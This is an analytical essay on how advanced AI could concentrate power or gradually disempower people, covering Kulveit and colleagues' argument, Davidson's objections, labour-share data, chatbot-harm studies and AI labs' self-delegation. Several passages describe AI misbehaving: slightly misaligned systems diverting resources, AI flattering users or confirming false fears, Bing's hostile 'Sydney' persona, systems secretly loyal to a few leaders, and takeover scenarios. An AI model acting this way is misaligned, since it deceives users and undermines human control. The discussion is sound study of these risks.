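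The argument doesn't show that an attack is likely. A government may doubt that superintelligence is close, or fear that even a limited strike would escalate. The United States let the Soviet Union acquire nuclear weapons, even though they threatened its survival. *Triple Risk* adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which leaves the two countries some room to avoid the trap. Katzke and Futerman themselves believe both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could verify the other's, which would require some form of agreement to limit AI.

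### One power or several

A successful fast bid would end the rivalry, but it might leave a very small group in charge. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check by doing their jobs. A head of state could order a loyal army of machines to seize power, or the leaders of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves before governments and armed forces came to rely on them. The risk is greatest when only a few people have access to the strongest AI, as they would after a fast and secretive race.

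Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about democracies, arguing that a country that races to protect its democracy could lose that democracy by winning. A system that could defeat a foreign superpower would also give the people who controlled it enormous power at home, probably too much for courts and elections to restrain. In a race, they would have built it quickly and without public debate.

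Bostrom argues for a "singleton", a single highest authority that could be a democratic world government rather than a dictatorship. It could prevent wars and arms races, enforce safety rules everywhere, and stop any one actor from releasing a technology that endangers everybody. Independent powers may fail to do these things even if they all want to, because each fears that the others will take advantage of its restraint. They may also have to keep sacrificing things people value, such as leisure or care for the weak, to avoid falling behind. On this view, even a stable balance of power is dangerous, because the pressure to compete remains.

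The case for a balance of powers starts with the risk that a single authority will be bad or mistaken. Nazi Germany fell because other countries were strong enough to defeat it. People in the Soviet bloc could see that life was better elsewhere, and some could leave. A world government would have no such outside check, and with AI to watch its citizens and enforce its orders, it might never have to give up power. Several independent powers can also try different policies and copy the ones that work. If one of them loses control of its AI, the others may be able to contain that AI.

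Neither case is decisive by itself. A singleton formed by broad consent, with limits on its power, would avoid much of the danger of a takeover, but a rushed victory by one country or company is unlikely to produce one. A balance between two dictatorships would do little for the people living under them. Rivalry can also concentrate power inside each country, and Eisenhower feared that permanent deterrence could lead to dictatorship.

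Humanity could recover from many wars, though perhaps not from one fought with the worst weapons AI could help design, while a regime that used AI to secure its power might last indefinitely. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future could therefore accept a higher chance of war than of permanent tyranny. But a long rivalry may still end with one side winning, so it carries some risk of tyranny as well as war.

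Barnett and Scher compare several paths by their risk of war and of harmful "lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime. They rate an American national project to dominate AI as high on both risks, and a world of mutual sabotage as high on war and medium on lock-in. They rate the present approach of light regulation as medium on both, and an internationally enforced halt, which they favour, as low on war and medium on lock-in. They give no probabilities for these judgements, but the ratings contradict the idea that a quick bid for dominance trades a risk of war for a risk of tyranny, because a country that makes the attempt first risks war and then, if it wins, tyranny.

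## How replacing people step by step can weaken human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future through ordinary decisions to replace workers, officials and artists with AI that does the same job better or more cheaply. This gradual disempowerment would weaken people's influence over the economy, the state and culture until they could no longer get it back. It could happen without a war, a seizure of power, a jump in AI capability or an AI system plotting against anyone.

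The argument is a reason to doubt that a transition made of small, safe steps must be safe as a whole. It is a weak reason to hurry, though, because a sudden transition could also make people unnecessary, and sooner.

### Why institutions depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues assume that large institutions, such as markets and governments, serve human interests fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will continue to. They give two reasons for this: people control institutions deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike, and institutions need people's work and thinking. A government that let its workers starve would soon run short of taxes and soldiers, whether or not it held elections. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

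AI could remove this dependence on people, which would also weaken deliberate control. A strike achieves little if the employer can do without the strikers. A boycott works only if the boycotters have money that the company wants. Votes would still choose the government, but they would have less effect if ministers could not understand or change the AI systems that carried out their policies.

According to the remaining premises, the damage might grow because institutions already reward some behaviour that hurts people, and AI may be better at earning those rewards. For example, a media company that makes money from attention could use AI to make its programmes more addictive. Institutions also influence one another, so a failure in one can spread. If institutions all stopped serving people at about the same time, people could lose the ability to control resources or affect decisions, and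 in the extreme case to feed themselves.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, summed up its central idea in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." History only partly supports this. Slave owners needed their slaves and treated them terribly. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments look after many of them well, partly because they vote and partly because today's workers expect to retire. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to cooperate, and people can have power for other reasons. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation governments still need, and nobody has seen how a government behaves when it needs almost none of its citizens.

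Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge older versions of the idea. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe. For instance, an AI system told to reduce reported crime might make crimes harder to report. Christiano also thought training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on this.

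Andrew Critch wrote in 2021 about harmful processes that no single agent controls. In a later version, Critch and Stuart Russell imagined a "production web" of automated companies. Companies automate to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close faster. Once these companies can supply everything they need from one another, they have no commercial reason to protect people. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to human extinction, a personal judgement not based on a model.

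### What AI could change in the economy, the state and culture

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and Kulveit and colleagues say about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so businesses do well by supplying it. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas also want to earn a living. If AI does the work, most of the money will no longer go to workers, and businesses will cater to whoever has it instead.

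Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to decide which sum to do. AI may eventually do both. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision could lose to competitors that don't, since AI systems work around the clock, don't need years of training and can be copied. Employers also pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for them. People may respond by not training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave fewer people able to take the work back later.

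People could stay rich while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Duvenaud expects the early period to be pleasant for most people, because goods and services would become much cheaper. The danger would come after the machine economy had doubled in size many times and land or energy had become scarce. An acre that houses a family might then be worth far more as a site for computers.

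Governments need people to carry out orders as well as to pay taxes. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would remove their power to refuse orders, even if nobody was planning a coup. AI could also help the authorities predict and break up protests, and it might draft and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to follow without another AI. A government might accept all this for respectable reasons, such as lower costs or fear of falling behind a rival state.

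Duvenaud adds that mass unemployment could make governments less tolerant. A country can put up with disruptive protests when most people have to be at work the next day. If 30% or 40% of adults had nothing else to do, and AI helped them organise, a government might restrict protest to keep the country running. People would also compete for shares of the same public payments, so each group would have reason to resent the political influence of the others. Duvenaud concedes that this competition could be less severe if people won larger payments for everyone.

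Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean people's beliefs, customs and values as well as their art. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an idea that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and passed ideas to one another.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and people did much of the spreading, but the episode shows that a pattern of behaviour can survive partly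 because AI systems reproduce it easily.

### A government that no longer lives off wages

It is easier to follow how these changes affect one another by looking at a single country. Suppose the country has a national income of 100 units and taxes all income at 30%. AI then triples the size of the economy but halves total wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| AI companies' profits | 0 | 210 |
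| Other profits and rents | 40 | 60 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Part of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Revenue lost if half of all wage income disappears | 30% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if half of the AI companies leave | none | 35% |

Before the change, a government that ruined its workers would also have ruined itself. The damage to the government would have been greater than the table shows, because businesses that need workers would also have lost profits. After the change, the government can safely offend workers but not AI companies.

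Now suppose the government pays half of its revenue to citizens who own no businesses. Their income after tax rises from 42 units to 66, but about two-thirds of it is now a payment that the government could cut. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The government has solved the economic problem, but people now rely on it to stay benevolent just when it needs them less.

The AI companies might next ask for permission to automate more of the civil service, and threaten to leave if they don't get it. They can spend some of their profits on election campaigns, and many voters may get their news through the companies' own assistants. If this persuades voters that more automation is good for them, the government has even less reason to refuse. Once AI runs the tax office and the police, officials can no longer exert pressure by striking either. The tobacco industry similarly used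 its profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes.

Oil-rich countries are the nearest real precedent. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly off income from sources such as oil a rentier state, and have found that its government can often ignore citizens whose taxes it doesn't need, while paying off the army and the elite. This outcome is not inevitable, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A government that had to win elections would risk losing office if it cut the payments in the example. But Norway still relies on its citizens' work, so it is an imperfect test of what happens when a government can do without that work.

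Using one institution to correct another can also cause new problems. A government could protect people from manipulative AI by regulating what AI systems tell them, but this would give it more control over what citizens know. Giving voters more direct power over the government would make it more vulnerable to whatever was influencing voters. Kulveit and colleagues don't show that such remedies must fail, and institutions that influence one another can also correct one another. Their example of the tobacco industry supports both possibilities, since governments did eventually restrict smoking.

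### Would people keep their share of the wealth?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, found the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People who lose their wages may still own companies, land and shares. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

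Kulveit replied below the post that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely more on an institution that was becoming less dependable. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work. A pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing to live on. This is a good answer, but it shows only that a failure of the state would do more damage, not that a failure is likely.

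Kulveit also doubted that people could keep their share of a rapidly changing economy. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution and had excellent political connections, but entrepreneurs captured most of the new wealth. Suppose one group starts with half of a country's wealth and earns 10% a year on it, while the owners of the other half earn 20%. After twenty years the first group is nearly seven times as rich as before, but its share has fallen to 15%.

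Davidson expects AI advisers to prevent this by investing people's money well. The participant who replied for Kulveit pointed out that good advice isn't enough if the law keeps people out of the best investments. At the time, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as they restrict people. The rules may therefore move wealth from most people to a few investors, but that doesn't explain why it would end up with AI.

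For people as a whole to lose their wealth, AI systems or the companies they run would need to keep income that no person controls. One critic of Davidson suggested that this could happen even if competition kept most AI wages low. Some companies today reinvest their profits to grow, and an AI-run company might do the same. It could also disguise its own consumption as a business expense, which would make it hard to tax. Davidson found the last possibility interesting, but as long as people own the company, they can in principle stop this.

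Ownership might not bring control, however. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. A commenter objected that kings did not lose this power smoothly and unnoticed. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, its allies overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. That looks more like a violent AI takeover than like gradual disempowerment. The commenter saw a closer parallel in the French court's enjoyment of Voltaire, whose writing helped persuade some aristocrats that they should have less power.

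Duvenaud told Wiblin that there was no "slam-dunk" explanation of why people would fail to keep even a small share of the machine economy forever. A small share of an enormous economy could keep everyone in comfort. On the evidence so far, the case for relative disempowerment is much stronger than the case that people would lose the means to live.

Davidson's other main objection is that people could ask truthful AI advisers where current trends were leading. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could act on a warning and agree to change course. Two of Kulveit's defenders replied that political leaders often appoint bad advisers now, and that even well-informed leaders may fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. A leader might also accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. If enough leaders did this,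 the rest might have to do the same to keep up.

These replies show how a warning could fail, but not that it usually would. Davidson expects rivals to meet many times, which makes cooperation easier, and the research on repeated races between companies supports this if each side can see what the other is doing. He also thinks AI could help them negotiate.

Not every handover weakens human control. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to let well-behaved AI make decisions could be a serious mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people who delegate decisions are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over important goals and have no realistic way to restore it. For example, a city that lets AI run its traffic lights, but can switch back to the old system next week, has given up very little control.

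### What if every AI obeys its user?

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the argument still holds if AI systems do what their developers want and handle conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. It would fail if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but hardly anyone expects developers to achieve that soon. Even under the weaker definition, Davidson is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

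Human control depends heavily on whom the AI obeys. Kulveit expects a company's AI to serve the company, and a government's AI to serve the state, even against the wishes of the people nominally in charge. A chief executive who ordered the AI to put public welfare ahead of profit might lose the job. Kulveit also says that if government AI obeyed the American president personally, it would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that both the state and its citizens would fight this. Davidson replied by asking why leaders wouldn't foresee their loss of power and change the AI's goals.

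Neither arrangement is good for ordinary citizens. Perhaps nobody can change the direction of institutions if AI serves them, while a few people rule everyone else if it serves the leaders. Davidson accepts that this rule by a few could come about without a coup, because those who own and control AI could keep their power while everyone else gradually lost theirs through markets and politics. So even if AI is obedient, the argument still gives fairly good reason to worry that most people will lose control. It gives weaker reason to worry that everyone will, because somebody powerful would usually have both the means and a strong reason to stop the process.

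Davidson's own best attempt at a scenario in which everyone loses power starts with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AI systems are slightly misaligned. They don't try to seize power, but they divert a growing share of what they produce to worthless aims. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. Users come to believe the diversion is harmless or even good, and choose assistants that agree with them. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use systems that keep more than 99% of the benefit for themselves and leave their owners the rest. Davidson judged this scenario coherent but thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely.

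A second version assumes that researchers have solved alignment. Companies could build truthful AI but don't, because it would say embarrassing things about them and customers prefer flattery. The few people who still want the truth own less than 1% of the world's wealth. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but noted that AI has to be truthful about things people can check and that company staff would want honest systems for their own use.

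Both versions are more plausible in a slow transition than in a fast one, because they need many competitors and years of cultural change. A fast transition led by one or two companies is more likely to leave a few people in charge. But a slow transition also gives people time to correct mistakes. Davidson thinks slight misalignment may not last, since companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on it over several years. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that a solution might exist but go unused if aligned systems performed much worse than others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the whole argument assumes AI keeps improving without interruption. The argument also assumes that people don't notice the danger and resist in time.

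### What researchers have measured

If AI were already making workers less necessary, one might expect the labour share, the percentage of output paid to workers, to fall. In American businesses outside farming, it fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure is preliminary and covers about three-quarters of the economy. Fortune (2026) had reported a lower figure, 52.8%, for the previous quarter, which must since have been revised upward if 53.0% is the record low.

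AI is probably not the main cause of the decline in the labor share. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) shows that the share stayed around 63% until the end of the twentieth century, then began a long decline in the early 2000s. Its fall since the pandemic looks much like what happened after earlier recessions. Gregory Daco, an economist at EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits mostly came before the AI boom.

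Some of the decline in labour's share of income may not be real. The economists Zidar and Zwick found that about a third of it comes from business owners who report their own pay as profit for tax reasons, according to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. The economist Joel Prakken argues that, after correcting for the recent surge in customs duties, labour's share has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

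A steady labour share wouldn't rule out trouble later, though. In a simplified simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. Pay could therefore look healthy until shortly before it collapses.

Studies of chatbot use give more direct evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 severe cases daily.

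In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' fears that secret agents were following them. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner, and some users later regretted sending words that weren't their own. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Losing a skill did not count by itself, since someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars may still be going where they want to go.

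These figures mostly describe a potential for harm, because researchers usually can't see what a user values or does after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, which they regard as a minimum. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That could reflect changes in Claude, in who left feedback, or in how much users trusted AI.

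Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to the average one, and this is the finding that bears most on Davidson's hope for truthful advisers. Companies that train AI to please its users could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. But the study covers one company's product, and several of its authors worked for that company. It also measures effects on individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment is mainly about people's collective power over institutions. Sharma and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that if people who let AI make their value judgements outperform those who don't, more and more important work could reflect values that nobody really holds.

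Attempts to measure collective influence have only begun. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects such indicators. Most of these measure how much people use AI, not how much power people have lost. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, programmers who let AI write all their code may be more powerful than before. The post suggests adding interviews with the people who use AI in each field.

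In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose looking at which groups can settle a decision by themselves. On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question. If AI systems replace two members, one person and the two systems can outvote the other two people. If they replace three, the systems can decide everything without any human votes. The smallest winning group has three members in every case, so the loss of human control shows in who can form that group rather than in its size.

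Human control is harder to score in real institutions. A board of five people who approve whatever an AI recommends would still count as fully human, and an AI that only draws up the list of options can determine the result without a vote. Moon and Boudreaux include this influence over the options in their model. They also recommend that organisations check whether they could go back to human decisions if they had to, which depends on keeping enough people who still know how to make them.

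## Why small handovers may offer no clear point at which to stop

An organisation that hands its work to AI one task at a time has to decide at some point that it has handed over enough. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a choice with this structure in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A person agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through the body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer can't feel any difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week the wearer may try out all the settings, but must then go back to the current one and either stay there or move up by one. Each move up earns $10,000 and can't be reversed.

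Every move looks worthwhile, because it brings $10,000 and adds no pain that the wearer can notice. But someone who accepts every offer ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that they would gladly return the money to switch the device off. The wearer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that someone whose preferences form a loop like this cannot rank the options from best to worst.

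The wearer has tried the highest setting and knows how much it hurts, so ignorance doesn't explain the bad ending. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* quotes Quinn as ruling out a lack of willpower too. Quinn also held that no amount of testing would identify a first setting worse than 0, so the wearer cannot stop just before it.

The encyclopedia entry applies the puzzle to whole societies, using work by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou on pollution. One more day of producing some luxury doesn't noticeably affect anyone's health, but decades of it can. Andreou argues that a society could ruin its environment this way even if all its members wanted the same things. Similarly, a world government with no rivals could hand over too much to AI, one useful step at a time, even though people usually blame excessive delegation on competition.

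### Handovers that become harder to undo

Suppose a tax office employs 1,000 trained officials, 50 for each of twenty kinds of decision. AI learns to make these decisions one kind at a time. Each handover saves 50 salaries, the decisions seem as good as before, and the 50 officials leave.

Unlike the wearer of Quinn's device, the tax office can go back if something goes wrong. But it would have to train new officials, and only trained officials can teach them. If the trained staff can double every year, then

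years needed to rebuild = log₂(1,000 / officials left)

| Tasks handed over | Officials left | Time added by the latest handover | Total time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 27 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 750 | 34 days | 5 months |
| 10 | 500 | 50 days | 1 year |
| 15 | 250 | 96 days | 2 years |
| 19 | 50 | 1 year | 4.3 years |
| 20 | 0 | no limit | impossible without outside help |

Each handover saves the office the same amount of money. The first adds 27 days to the time it would take to return the work to people, which hardly anyone would consider a reason to refuse. The nineteenth adds a year, and the twentieth removes the last people who could teach the work. The office's accounts show none of this, because the office pays for it only if it tries to go back.

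A real tax office could also rehire people who had left, borrow officials from elsewhere or have AI train newcomers. But rehiring and borrowing become harder if every tax office automates at once and people stop studying tax. Training by AI is of little use if the office wants to return to human staff because it no longer trusts the AI.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar loss of skill in governments. Visible crises keep drawing analysts away from long-term problems, and the experts on those problems eventually leave. Rebuilding their expertise then competes for funding with AI that already does the work. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. The simulation's equations assume that decline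 causes further decline, so these numbers illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

Delegation also differs from the puzzle in that nobody can try out a fully automated society before deciding anything, as the wearer can with setting 1,000. People therefore disagree about whether the last step would leave them miserable or very well off. If it would leave them well off, they have no reason to stop early.

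### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn's remedy is to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive then. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, quotes Quinn's principle that a reasonable strategy "that correctly anticipated all facts" still binds the person who adopted it. The exact point can be somewhat arbitrary. Setting 300 may be no better than 301, but a person who treats that as a reason to go on will have the same reason at every later setting.

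The condition about anticipating all the facts is hard to meet with AI. Someone who decided in 2020 which tasks AI should never do could fairly say in 2026 that they hadn't known what it would be able to do. A limit based on how quickly people could take the work back would survive such surprises better than a list of forbidden tasks. If the tax office resolved never to hand over more than it could take back within six months, it would stop after five handovers, however good the AI became. But it would give up three-quarters of the possible savings, with no benefit if the AI was reliable.

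White objects that breaking a plan can't fully explain what the wearer does wrong, because someone who drifts up to 1,000 without ever making a plan has still made a mistake. White therefore judges the wearer by the plan it would have been reasonable to make. By this standard, a company could not excuse itself by pointing out that it never promised to stop.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that no single step has to be the mistake. Writing a good book takes many hours of work, although the writer could have skipped any one of them. Similarly, the self-torturer has to stop somewhere in an acceptable range of settings, although no particular setting is the right one. By this reasoning, critics of AI handovers only need to show that the series as a whole goes too far, which answers the common defence that they can't explain why a particular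 handover does.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who think neighbouring settings do differ in a way that matters. The wearer could try each setting many times and record how it felt. One setting might seem moderately painful in 3.7% of trials and the next in 4%. Nobody could feel that difference in a single trial, but it is evidence that the second setting is more painful. At some setting, the extra pain will no longer be worth $10,000.

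Records of this kind help if the harm builds up a little with every step. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that such records don't help if each step carries its own small chance of disaster, as each cigarette might carry a small chance of starting a cancer. The next step is then always as risky as the last, so no step is a clearer place to stop than any other. Careful measurement could therefore reveal a slow loss of human skill, but a long run of successful handovers would give little warning of a rare catastrophe.

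A plan also has to hold when people are tempted to abandon it. The encyclopedia entry gives the examples of a pension scheme that penalises early withdrawals and of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows how easily a company can abandon a plan that nobody else enforces. According to The Decoder, the company now wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Some AI developers may want to be restrained, as Odysseus did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes one commentator, Ruxandra Teslo, whose impression is that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

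### Whether gradual dangers get less scrutiny

In a 2020 online discussion of takeoff speeds, one participant argued that people examine a danger more carefully when it has an obvious threshold. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on its largest particle collider in 2008, physicists checked whether the collisions could create something that would destroy the Earth. In both cases, people knew the deadline for an answer. When AI becomes more capable gradually, there is no such deadline, so developers may take each step without a full review.

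Two cases are not much evidence. Both reviews found no serious danger and the projects went ahead, so the cases show that people will investigate a sudden danger but not that they would stop for one. People have also acted on dangers that built up slowly. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. The participant who made the argument still thought a slow takeoff was probably safer overall, partly because engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem in time.

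A more persuasive part of the argument is that each harmless step makes warnings sound more alarmist. Some loss of concern is reasonable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that delegating to AI is dangerous and, if it is, each handover has a 2% chance of causing visible harm. Twenty harmless handovers should then lower the estimated chance of danger from 50% to about 40%. If the harm would begin only after many more handovers, the first twenty should not reassure anyone. People who take a quiet start as proof of safety are therefore concluding far too much.

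### Small harms that add up to a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" kind, a superintelligence does something abrupt and overwhelming. In the "accumulative" kind, many AI systems cause smaller harms that make one another worse and weaken society, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative kind also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions may run smoothly while they stop serving people.

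Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Citizens no longer trust their governments, which watch them closely. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can use household devices to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, but governments can't coordinate a response because each has its own crisis and few people believe what they are told. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

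One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic shows how quickly a disruption can spread, but economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh argues more convincingly that societies could become fragile without noticing, since a loss of resilience may not show until something tests it. Kasirzadeh recommends that regulators in different sectors share what they see, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

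### Would people simply go along with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that a society would slide into disaster this passively. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that slows or reverses a process. Much of this missing feedback, Jedlička says, comes from people noticing what is happening and objecting.

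People act on their interpretation of events, which may differ from the facts. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction that people will lose control to AI can instead help prevent that loss, because people who believe it may act to keep control. Jedlička adds that when a company dismisses workers, the political effect depends more on whether the public blames AI than on whether AI was the cause.

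Such beliefs can also lead to organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to it. The United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions, so the outcome could differ between them, and a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

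Jedlička calls the most extreme version of this a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life caused by people's expectation of superhuman AI. It may come before the AI exists, and could even prevent anyone from building it.

The critique is right that the two accounts say little about conflict, but it overstates how one-sided they are. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and a note discusses feedback that could contain the damage up to some threshold. Some of Jedlička's mechanisms also make handovers harder to reverse. The paper describes how countries settled on a railway gauge that became difficult to change, and it cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with home robots within days. People attached to an AI system may well defend it.

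Resistance can also fail, as the Luddites' did. Jedlička concedes that crushing a revolt may strengthen the existing order, and that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before unrest interrupts them. The paper shows that resistance is likely but doesn't estimate how often it would succeed.

Two recent cases show that people can still take tasks back from AI. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune. In September, New York City banned elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts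 Really Ban It?* (2026).

The California ban followed a visible incident, so it fits the view that sudden dangers get more attention. It was also limited, and Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The school bans are better evidence for Jedlička. Any harm from AI to children's learning would probably build up over years, yet the districts acted without waiting for a disaster. But both reversals were easy, because nearly every adult in California can drive and teachers still know how to teach without AI. Neither case shows what would happen once the people who used to do the work were gone.

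### Delegation inside AI laboratories

AI companies have handed a good deal of their own work to AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share rose by an average of about four percentage points a month, so perhaps no single month looked like a turning point.

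Claude's judgement about research has improved as well. In an internal test, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude made the same choice as the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code contributions.

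Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, which suggests that people are still heavily involved there. This doesn't show that Google is more cautious than Anthropic, because the two companies measured different things. The 88% figure also doesn't measure how much time a person spent on each change, which might be a minute or a week.

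Neither figure shows how hard it would be to go back. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If so, giving up AI assistance then would have reduced the company's research speed by less than half, provided that its staff could still do the work themselves. That is far from being unable to stop, although a company with close rivals might find even this loss unacceptable.

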